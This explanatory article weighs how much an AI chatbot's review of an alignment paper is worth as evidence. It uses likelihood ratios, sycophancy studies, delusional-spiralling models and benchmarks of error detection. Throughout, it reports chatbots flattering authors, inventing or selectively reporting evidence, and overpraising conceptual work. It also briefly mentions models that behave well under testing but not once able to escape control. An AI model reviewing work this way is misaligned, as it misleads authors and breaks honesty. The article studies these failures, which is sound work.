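# How much weight language model reviews give to alignment arguments

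## Alignment arguments, language model reviews and what makes a review evidence

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Writers define it differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the definition that much current research uses in practice, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This definition leaves out goals and values because scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. An alignment argument is a claim, with reasons, about how to make AI behave as intended or why an attempt to do so would fail.

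Some people who write these arguments work outside research institutions, and they often ask a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to assess their arguments. Any such assessment is a language model review, whether it is one line in a chat or a long report by several model agents (copies of a model working on separate parts of the job).

In a typical case, a software engineer who has never published research spends a few weeks talking with a chatbot about why advanced AI might turn against people. These conversations lead to a theory with its own name and some equations that the chatbot supplied. The engineer asks the chatbot to review the paper, and it calls the work "rigorous" and "original". The engineer then posts the paper online with that verdict in the introduction.

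Although the engineer is invented, the pattern is real. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a July 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists the joint discovery of a new alignment framework, "often involving evolution or recursion", among the signs that a conversation with a chatbot has gone wrong. A companion post from September 2025, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, adds that the person has usually published no peer-reviewed work in the area, and that the model tends to confirm the idea after more than eight turns of discussion or with the memory feature switched on. Both posts generalise from cases their writers had come across, so they describe the pattern well but don't show how common it is.

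How much a stranger should change their mind about the theory after reading the engineer's introduction depends partly on what the theory claims.

### Mathematical, empirical and conceptual claims

Some claims in alignment writing are mathematical, for example that under certain assumptions an agent with a particular reward function never gains by disabling its off switch. A proof settles such a claim, and a competent reader can check each line of the proof. Other claims are empirical, for example that a certain kind of training halves the rate at which a model cheats on coding tests. Researchers can test such a claim by repeating the experiment.

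A third group is conceptual. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) roughly defines a conceptual question as one where nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this definition. Two examples from alignment are the claim that any system clever enough to understand human values will come to share them, and the claim that a model which behaves well in every available test will still behave well once it could escape control. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the second claim.

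The whole field shares that difficulty. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that researchers cannot deploy an advanced system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead study stand-ins (honesty tests, weaker models, signals from inside the network) and judge what these imply about the advanced system. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "fuzzy", meaning they lack clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. They call tasks such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment "crisp".

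Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides alignment research along similar lines, by how evaluators can judge it. Experiments help with some of it and formal methods with some. The rest is conceptual work, including threat models, overall safety strategies and critiques of proposals that nobody can test yet, which evaluators can judge only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith rates the human record at this as fairly weak, given how long disagreements last in philosophy and politics. Some conceptual work later becomes testable. For example, Carlsmith includes early proposals for using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and researchers have since found ways to test some of the ideas behind them.

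A paper usually makes more than one kind of claim, so an honest review that checks only one kind can mislead. For example, the algebra in the off-switch theorem may be perfect while its definition of "shutdown" misses what people fear, which is perhaps that the system will copy itself elsewhere first. Whether a formal definition captures the intuitive idea is one of the conceptual questions that Cooper and colleagues list. A model could correctly find no errors in the algebra, and the author could then announce that AI has verified the theory.

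The meaning of "sound" is also less obvious for conceptual arguments. Cooper and colleagues propose grading arguments instead of conclusions because, they say, people find this easier to agree about. For example, although nobody knows whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, most readers could accept that the problem of infinite utilities is a fair objection to a version that ignores it and nearly irrelevant to one limited to finite cases. So, in a modest sense, a conceptual argument is sound if its reasoning withstands the objections that competent critics would raise.

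The kind of claim also seems to affect how models praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measures how often models praise a user's answer more than it deserves, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning, against 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions with known answers. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. Alignment theory is different from moral reasoning but also lacks an answer key, so a model's low rate of overpraise on chemistry is poor evidence that its praise for a conceptual paper is deserved.

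### Chat replies, fresh reviews and error searches

"Reviewed by an AI model" can describe quite different procedures. The one that takes the least effort is asking for a review in the conversation where the work was developed. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* explains why such a review tends to be favourable. Developers tune chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies. When a question has a correct answer, developers can train the model towards it, but on looser questions the training favours whatever raters liked. The resulting models are very good at inferring from small cues what a particular user hopes to hear. A three-week conversation contains many such cues, and the model may have written the equations it is reviewing.

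A fresh structured review removes most of those cues. The author opens a new session, ideally on a new account and at least with memory and personalisation off, attaches the paper and asks a fixed set of questions. The prompt in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* asks for a neutral summary, then whether the work is valid and novel and whether the mathematics contains errors. It also asks the model to weigh openly the possibility that somebody has been fooled. It does not mention that the paper is the user's own, because models often validate work presented that way. The post also advises authors to decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it, and not to take a critical answer back to the old conversation, where the original chatbot will probably talk them out of it.

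The most elaborate procedure uses several model agents to search for errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One agent divides the paper into segments and gives the harder ones more computing time. Other agents each examine one segment, with the whole paper as context. A last agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses web search to catch references to nonexistent papers or theorems. Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 equation or proof errors that had led to corrections or retractions. It found 89.7% of the errors, compared with 55.2% for a single request to the same underlying model.

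The Paper Assistant Tool looks for objective errors and suggests improvements, but it gives no overall grade. If it returns a paper with no serious complaint, the author has learned that it searched for serious problems and found none. The engineer in the example instead has a compliment from a participant in the project.

### What a verdict is worth

Probability theory offers a way to put a number on a compliment. The likelihood ratio of a verdict is how many times more probable that verdict is if the work is sound than if it is unsound. The base rate is the share of comparable submissions that are sound, before anyone reads a review. A reader starts from the base rate, writes it as odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio:

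odds after the review = odds before the review × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model praises 95% of sound alignment papers and 80% of unsound ones, and that 1% of such papers are sound. (All three figures are invented for the example.) Praise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. The odds begin at 1 to 99 and become 1.19 to 99, which is a probability of about 1.2%. Counting papers gives the same result. Out of 10,000:

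| | Sound papers | Unsound papers | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model praises | 95 | 7,920 | 1.2% |
| Model withholds praise | 5 | 1,980 | 0.25% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

The model in this example misses only one sound paper in twenty, but its praise is weak evidence of soundness because it also praises 80% of unsound papers. Of the papers it praises, 95 are sound and 7,920 are not. The absence of praise is stronger evidence. It occurs for 20% of unsound papers and 5% of sound ones, so it divides the odds that a paper is sound by four. If half of all papers were sound, praise would raise the probability that a paper is sound from 50% to 54%, and the absence of praise would lower it to 20%.

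The true base rate for outsiders' alignment theories could be above or below 1%. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* offers only the rough observation that far more people have been fooled than have made a real breakthrough. An author who feels certain they are an exception needs evidence, and a verdict that four in five unsound papers also receive provides very little.

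Praise is weaker evidence than criticism here because four papers in five get praise. A reader should expect it before opening the review, and expected news cannot change a belief by much. Political scientists know the same effect from studying advisers. Following a model that Calvert published in 1985, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that a biased adviser is useful to a decision maker because an unexpected recommendation from that adviser is a warning a neutral one could not give. Likewise, an author should pay attention when a chatbot inclined to agree refuses to. Its agreement is weak evidence, and weaker still if the author asked several times or asked several models with the same leaning.

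A harsh review is not informative just because it is harsh. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* notes that words like "brutally honest" can make a model severely critical, and that a critic who condemns everything is no better than one who praises everything. If the instruction leads the model to condemn 95% of unsound papers and 90% of sound ones, an unsound paper is only about 1.06 times as likely to be condemned as a sound one, so condemnation is very weak evidence against a paper.

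Judging a reviewer that looks for errors requires two rates. The detection rate is the share of known errors that the reviewer reports. The false alarm rate is the share of sound works in which it reports a serious error that is not there. People often quote only the detection rate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested a range of models and commercial tools, which caught between 30 and 71 of the errors. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the comments that matched no planted error were correct.

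The gap matters a good deal. Suppose the 71% figure is the chance that a reviewer reports a serious error in an unsound paper. If it also raises a false alarm in 10% of sound papers, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.29, or about 3.1, and raises the probability that the paper is sound from a 1% base rate to about 3%. If it raises a false alarm in 60% of sound papers, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and an objection lowers the odds that the paper is sound by a factor of only 1.2.

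Published tests often report a different quantity, precision. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an automated checker for AI papers, defines precision as the share of flagged issues that are actual mistakes. Its "recall" is the detection rate. A reviewer that makes fifty comments on each paper could be right in most of them and still allege a serious error in every sound paper.

### Objections that a reader can check

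So far the calculation treats a review as only a verdict, but a good objection also points to something a reader can check. In a paper on dual Banach spaces (a topic in functional analysis), the model accepted a false claim about a class of maps when given a single request. The Paper Assistant Tool constructed a counterexample, and the main theorem failed along with the claim. Once a mathematician has checked that counterexample, the tool's false alarm rate no longer matters for judging the objection.

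Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, states the general principle. Expert belief is evidence of truth because good arguments tend to exist for true things and experts tend to notice them. The expert's opinion therefore reaches the reader by way of the argument, and someone who knows the whole argument has little left to learn from the fact that an expert holds it:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

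A model's objection is evidence when the author can check it. If a review says that the third lemma assumes independence and the fifth violates it, the author can check both lemmas. Praise such as "rigorous and original" doesn't identify anything to check. But praise sometimes comes with reasons, and if a model fully proves a step that the author had only asserted, that proof deserves the same treatment as a counterexample.

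Yudkowsky attaches conditions that strongly affect the engineer. Readers must be able to follow the argument, or it is only impressive noise to them. Even if they can follow it, authority still deserves some weight. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and judging informal steps, which make up most of a conceptual argument, can take intuitions that come only with long experience. An outsider who cannot tell whether an objection to a conceptual claim is sound has to rely on the reviewer's track record, and therefore on the rates.

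### Agreement, accuracy and two rival answers

Authors sometimes try to strengthen a verdict by collecting more verdicts. *Multi-System Verification of AI Alignment Event*, a post that LessWrong rejected, offered the matching conclusions of five models as verification. Such agreement shows reliability, which is how far reviewers, or repeated runs of one reviewer, agree with each other. It doesn't show validity, which is how far their verdicts track the quality of the work. A model that praises every paper is perfectly reliable across runs but has no validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, argues that in its framework neither property bounds the other, so a high score on one guarantees nothing about the other.

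A reader of the engineer's paper needs to know whether its argument is valid, and there are two rival views of what language model review offers that reader. One is that it mainly detects errors, as the results of Jayaram and colleagues on proofs suggest, although authors who tried the tool also reported that it sometimes called correct arguments wrong. The other is that it mainly validates authors. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* says outright that a model's enthusiasm has no correlation with the quality of the idea, which in the terms above is a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. That judgement rests on one writer's experience with the chatbots of mid-2025, and Jayaram and colleagues tested a newer model on mathematics, so the two do not directly contradict each other.

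If a language model's reviews mainly detect errors, unsound papers should be praised much less often than sound ones, and the verdict should stay the same when the model is told who wrote the paper and what the author hopes to hear. If the reviews mainly validate authors, praise should depend on what the author seems to want, and adding a serious error to the paper should make little difference.

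## Theory: what approval is worth from a reviewer inclined to agree

Suppose a chatbot's praise depends partly on what the author hopes to hear. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled mathematically how a long conversation with such a chatbot changes a user's beliefs. Delusional spiralling is their term for people becoming dangerously confident of outlandish ideas after long chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines this pattern in real conversations. The user in the model is a Bayesian, meaning they revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given what they assume about the chatbot.

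### How the spiralling model works

The model concerns a single statement that is either true or false. Chandra and colleagues use the safety of vaccines as their example, but it could equally be the soundness of the engineer's theory. The user starts at 50% and then goes through up to 100 rounds of conversation, each with four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% confident of the falsehood voices it 70% of the time.
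2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the falsehood. The bot does not know which answer is true.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, the sycophancy parameter, it gives whatever report would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
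4. The user updates, assuming that the bot always reports accurately and never picks its evidence to please.

Each report therefore multiplies the user's odds on its conclusion by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts at even odds passes 99% confidence once one side has 12 more reports than the other. An author who started from a 1% base rate would need 23 more favorable reports than unfavorable ones to become 99% sure that the theory was sound.

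Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user at some point became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial bot (π = 0), although honest evidence can point the wrong way by chance. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reached 50% at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about the world and users are as likely to end up on one side as the other. For conversations of unlimited length, the model implies rates of roughly 0.8% for the impartial bot, 3% at π = 0.1 and 30% at π = 0.5. Chandra and colleagues suggest a π of 0.5 to 0.7 as an order-of-magnitude estimate for real language models.

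The rates climb this steeply because of feedback. At π = 0.5, the average reply moves users towards the truth if they give the truth at least a 40% chance. Below 40%, they voice the falsehood so often that the average reply moves them further from the truth. To separate this feedback from the effect of false information, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every π above zero.

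### True statements and forewarned users

Preventing the bot from inventing evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A factual sycophant can report only evidence it has drawn, but it can choose the piece that suits the user. When the user voices the falsehood, at least one of the two pieces drawn supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. A review is selective in the same way if it truthfully says a paper's algebra is correct but doesn't mention a faulty definition.

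Chandra and colleagues then gave users a warning. These informed users know how the sycophantic bot works, start out treating every value of π as equally likely, and infer both π and the truth from the conversation. The warning lowered the rate of delusion at every level of sycophancy. With a bot that could invent evidence, the rate stayed above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5 and declined from 0.6 upwards, because such constant agreement is easy to notice. A sycophantic bot limited to true facts misled informed users more often than one that could invent evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

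A general bound keeps the remaining risks for informed users small. If a user starts at even odds and has a correct picture of the bot, including how likely each level of sycophancy is, the chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over those levels. The large effects therefore come from users who calculate ideally but wrongly assume the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues still consider the smaller risks serious, since a tenth of a percent of a billion users is a million people.

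Two further assumptions of the original model matter for someone with a new alignment theory. The first is that the user learns only from the bot, never from a colleague or a failed test. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a follow-up, adds outside factors such as the quality of sources to the equations, and finds that belief can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional. The second assumption is that users voice the falsehood only as often as they believe it, whereas an author may present the theory hopefully every time. At π = 0.5, 70% of the replies to that author would support an unsound theory from the first round onwards, compared with 45% of the first replies to the original model's undecided user.

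### When people can allow for flattery

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by treating sycophancy as biased sampling. Their chatbot produces examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user has stated. Since it would produce the same examples if the hypothesis were wrong, users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each grows more confident.

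Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. Seeing 8-10-12 encourages someone who guessed "increases by two", but it fits both that guess and the real rule. Of the participants who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1. The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker, because 8.4% of participants succeeded when the examples were chosen to confirm their guess and 14.1% when the examples were chosen to contradict it, a difference that could easily be chance.

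*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, comes closest to rebutting the spiralling model. Participants were given decisions about matters such as lotteries, savings and public policy and said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had the chat than if they did not. A version prompted to flatter more removed most of this convergence, but it did not drive people apart.

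Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with a model of their own, in which the chatbot's message is its honest estimate plus a slant towards the user's leaning:

message = honest estimate + slant

A user who knows how large the slant usually is can subtract it, so sycophancy changes decisions only if it is stronger than the user expects. Uncertainty about the slant still makes the advice noisier and therefore less useful. Suppose the user's own uncertainty and the error in the reviewer's honest estimate both have a variance of 1. The advice should get half the weight in the final judgement if the user knows the slant exactly, but only a quarter if the slant has a variance of 2.

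The two models differ in what flattery does to the information in a reply. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the message still contains everything the chatbot knows, with flattery added. In the spiralling model, a sycophantic reply replaces the evidence or selects from it, so a reader can't recover what is missing by discounting the praise. Either could be true of a review. If a chatbot gives every paper two points too many on a ten-point scale, a reader can still learn from the difference between a 9 and a 6. If it calls every paper rigorous and original, the reader can't use that praise to tell the papers apart. The experiment also involved short decisions that participants had only just been given, so it is weak evidence about authors who have spent weeks on a theory.

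An author's checking habits could make flattery more likely. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to seem as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by pushing answers away from what the user already believes, because bold answers look well informed. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards the user's belief, where fewer people check, even though nobody rewards agreement directly. Cheng and Reshidi do not show that any company reasons this way, but an author who looks up every objection and accepts every compliment is checking in the way that favours sycophancy in their model.

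### Asking until the answer is favourable

So far the loss has come from the chatbot. Authors can add to it by asking more than once. Suppose a reviewer approves 60% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones (invented figures again). One approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 1% base rate to about 3%. Now suppose that the author is willing to ask up to ten times and reports only that the reviewer approved. All a reader can conclude is that at least one of ten tries succeeded. If the tries are independent, the likelihood ratio of that news is

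(1 − 0.4¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.9999 / 0.8926 ≈ 1.12

Nearly all sound papers get at least one approval in ten tries, but so do 89% of unsound ones. Most of the loss comes within the first few tries:

| Tries the author is willing to make | Sound papers with at least one approval | Unsound papers with at least one approval | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 2.33 |
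| 3 | 93.6% | 48.8% | 1.92 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 67.2% | 1.47 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 89.3% | 1.12 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 98.8% | 1.01 |

If the author discloses every review, readers can count the refusals as well as the approval. Each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8, so it halves the odds that the paper is sound. An approval on the second try therefore has a combined ratio of 1.5. On the third try the ratio is 0.75, so the full record counts slightly against the paper. One approval and nine refusals have a ratio of about 0.006, which is strong evidence that the paper is unsound. An author who hides the nine refusals can present the same ten reviews as weak evidence in favour.

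When an author sends the same request to the same model again, the new verdict is unlikely to be independent of the first. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven openly available models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference solution. On their main set of questions, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten verdicts contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

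When repeated verdicts are this similar, asking again rarely turns a refusal into an approval, so an approval loses less of its value as evidence. With the approval rates above, Zhang and Martinez's statistical model gives "at least one approval in ten" a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 at a correlation of 0.50 and 2.8 at 0.93. But ten approvals in a row are then only slightly stronger evidence than one. If an author rewords the request or switches chatbots between tries, the verdicts become more independent, and the likelihood ratio for at least one approval falls back towards 1.12.

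### Several models with shared errors

An author may also report that five different models all approved. If the models err independently and each approval has a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, which would raise a 1% base rate to 71%. Models that make the same mistakes provide much less. Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent reviewers that a correlated group is worth, where n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between their errors:

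effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, effective reviewers. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports 0.56 among three leading models from different companies. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, about 1.7 here. Using 1.5 instead of 5 as a rough exponent reduces the combined ratio from 243 to about 5. A ratio of 5 raises the probability that the paper is sound from 1% to about 5%.

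The formula comes from the variance of a group's average error. If each of n reviewers has error variance v and every pair of reviewers' errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. For m independent reviewers, it is v / m. The effective number of reviewers is the m that makes the two variances equal.

The derivation depends on assumptions that may not hold for a given set of chatbots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, notes that the pairwise correlations must be roughly equal, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula compares raw error variances correctly only if all reviewers have the same error variance. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. If a few models share a blind spot, the average correlation can fall while the majority's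 decisions get worse.

The r in the formula is the correlation between reviewers' errors, which is easy to confuse with how often they agree. Two excellent reviewers will agree on almost everything because both are right. Calculating r requires a set of papers whose quality is already known, so five favourable reviews of one paper are not enough.

### Hidden prompts and discarded reviews

Approval rates belong to a model and a prompt together, so a reader who doesn't know the prompt doesn't know the rates. Suppose the author used either a neutral prompt, with approval rates of 60% and 20%, or an encouraging one, with the rates of 95% and 80% from the earlier example. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 3 under the neutral prompt and 1.19 under the encouraging one. If both prompts seem equally likely, the reader has to average the approval rates before dividing:

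(0.60 + 0.95) / (0.20 + 0.80) = 1.55

This ratio is well below the midpoint of the two ratios because the encouraging prompt produces most of the approvals. An approval is therefore also evidence that the prompt was the encouraging one. If the author tried both prompts and kept the more favorable result, the ratio falls further.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a similar problem in economics. A persuader runs one experiment in public, and can then run more in private and reveal only the results that help. The audience trusts the persuader less when it does not know how many private experiments were possible. If the audience knows that the limit was three, the persuader can show three further results to prove that nothing is hidden. Drug companies face a version of this problem, because they register some trials in advance but can run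 unregistered ones later and hold back the results.

Chatbots have no such limit, since another review takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) analyses a persuader who can prove that each disclosed result is real but not that there were no others. An author who links to a complete chat transcript is in the same position. The transcript shows the prompt, which is an improvement, but not how many other chats the author deleted. Publishing the prompt, the model and the number of runs in advance would help further, although the author could still have run trial reviews beforehand.

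### Measuring a reviewer with control papers

A reader who has the prompt can estimate the likelihood ratio by using it to have the same model review control papers, some known to be sound and some known to be unsound, each in a new session. The reader decides beforehand what counts as approval. The estimated ratio is the share of sound controls that the model approves divided by the share of unsound controls that it approves. If the author may have picked the best of ten reviews, each control should also get ten reviews and count as approved if any of them is an approval.

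Estimating the ratio of these approval rates precisely takes more than ten papers of each kind. If a model approves 6 of 10 sound controls and 2 of 10 unsound ones, the estimated ratio is 3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 11, so approval could still be worthless as evidence. With 60 of 100 and 20 of 100, the interval narrows to about 2.0 to 4.6. Running the same ten papers many times doesn't solve the problem, because repeated verdicts on one paper are strongly correlated. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share.

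The ratio can be very low. On one set of questions, the smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested accepted about 88% of correct answers and 79% of incorrect ones. Its approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, the same as one approval in ten independent tries from the much better reviewer in the earlier example. When the gap between the two acceptance rates was small, human-checked examples improved the estimate of how many answers were correct overall but did not help identify which ones. A reader can use calibration to decide when to ignore a weak reviewer, but not to make that reviewer's approval good evidence.

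The controls also need to resemble the paper in question. If the sound ones are polished journal articles and the unsound ones are rough drafts by amateurs, a model that responds only to polish will look like a good judge of soundness. Famous papers are a poor choice because the model may recognise them. One solution is to pair each sound paper with a copy that has one essential step broken, so that style and subject stay the same. This works best for mathematics, because experts may disagree about which version of a conceptual argument is sound.

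Control papers are hardly practical for testing the engineer's original review, because its verdict came after several weeks of conversation and a fair test would require a similar conversation about every control paper.

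## Tests on papers with known errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's detection rate is to give it a paper with a known error and see whether the review mentions it. Testers either plant errors in good papers or collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake. Detection rates in these tests range from almost zero to about 90%. Much of that variation comes from which errors the testers chose and what they asked the model to do.

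### Flaws that left the reviews unchanged

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered papers so that a claim no longer followed from the evidence given for it, a flaw that can ruin any argument. They describe an empirical paper as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the finding that the paper claims to contribute. A language model extracted this structure from 133 papers accepted at leading AI conferences and then broke it in one of three places.

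Some edits changed the finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause, swapping cause and effect or dropping a condition. Others added a claim to the conclusion without experimental support. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the altered version also claimed "an even greater improvement of 7%". The remaining edits weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusion unchanged. The edits produced 391 flawed papers. Human annotators checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, although they often disagreed about individual cases.

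Automatic reviews also change in response to trivial edits, so Dycke and Gurevych made 540 harmless versions as a control, with British spelling, passive sentences, typos or a different layout. They compared the review of every altered version with the review of the original by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. If a reviewer detects broken reasoning, its reviews should change more for the flawed versions than for the harmless ones.

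None of the twelve reviewer set-ups reacted significantly more to flawed papers than to harmless versions on any of the three measures. To check that the measures could register a detection, Dycke and Gurevych also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score. They divided each reviewer's extra reaction to flawed papers by the ordinary variation between harmless versions. The result was 1.70 for the artificial reviewer and 0.13 for the best real one.

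If a review comes out the same whether or not the claims follow from the results, its likelihood ratio for that kind of flaw is 1. The experiment comes close to showing this, but harmless edits changed the reviews so much that an occasional detection could go unnoticed. A review can also mention a flaw in one sentence without any change in its score or general tone. And the reviewers ran on models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which were already dated by 2026.

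In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) took 115 of these papers, each in three flawed versions, and had a model judge whether any weakness listed in the review identified the planted error. Three systems that prompt a large open-weight model to write reviews found 15%, 19% and 21% of the errors. ProReviewer, a much smaller model trained to keep a log of claims and open questions while it reads, found 27%, so even the best of these systems missed almost three quarters of the broken reasoning.

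Fang and colleagues then examined 150 of ProReviewer's misses. When the planted error was an altered result, the system had not compared the altered number with the relevant table or figure in about half the cases. When the error was an altered conclusion, the system had noted the problem in its log in 44% of the cases but listed other weaknesses in the final review. An author who asks only for a review may therefore never see an objection that the system has already found. Reversals of cause and effect were the hardest to catch, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound reasonable and only the design of the experiment shows which claim the experiment supports.

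### Asking models to find the error

A review has to cover novelty, clarity and much else, so asking a model for one may not show how well it can find errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked only for errors. To build the test, they had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list the central claims of papers accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and rewrite passages so that one of those claims no longer held. The model that planted each error then searched the altered paper without being told where the error was, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. About 5% of GPT 5's errors and 32% of Gemini's remained after all the filtering. The final test has 713 papers with one planted error each.

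Five models could each list up to ten suspect passages per paper, starting with the most serious. GPT 5 did best, with the planted error somewhere in its list for 39.1% of papers, in its top three passages for 19.2%, and in first place for 9.0%. The other models included the error in their lists for between 20% and 35% of papers.

These scores are low partly because the test includes only errors that a strong model had just failed to find, so they are a poor measure of the share of ordinary mistakes that GPT 5 would catch. GPT 5 typically flagged nine passages, and an author would have to check all nine for a 39% chance that one contained the planted error.

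Planted errors may also differ from the ones that people make. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 91 errors in 83 real papers. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known one. The 6.1% may understate how often o3 was right, because the test counted every other report as false, even if it pointed to a real error that nobody had recorded.

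The 21.1% also averages over very different kinds of errors. In four runs, o3 found none of the duplicated images in SPOT, but it found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once. So in 2025 a model could already catch many mistakes in mathematics if someone ran it repeatedly and checked everything it reported.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Jayaram and colleagues designed the Paper Assistant Tool to get the benefit of repeated runs with fewer false reports. Checking a long proof takes a lot of written reasoning, and a single request can run out of room before the model has checked the whole paper. Repeating the request gives the model more room, but every run may concentrate on the same section, and each adds its own mistaken objections. In their example, each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, so someone has to read about 100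 reported problems to find one that matters.

The tool avoids some of this by splitting the paper into segments, reviewing each one separately and merging the reports. Each segment groups related pages, such as the theory or the experiments, even if they are not consecutive. Each review agent also has the whole paper, so it can compare a step in a proof with a much earlier definition.

The 29 errors in the tool's test were the equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The full tool found 26 of them (89.7%), and a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, found 16 (55.2%). With so few errors, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: roughly 74% to 96% for the tool and 38% to 72% for the single call. SPOT's papers date from 2024 onwards, so the training data of a model released in 2026 may include some of them or their withdrawal notices.

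The comparison table in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* lists 21.1% as the best earlier result on SPOT. That figure covers every kind of error, including duplicated images, so using it as a baseline for proofs overstates how much models improved on them between 2025 and 2026.

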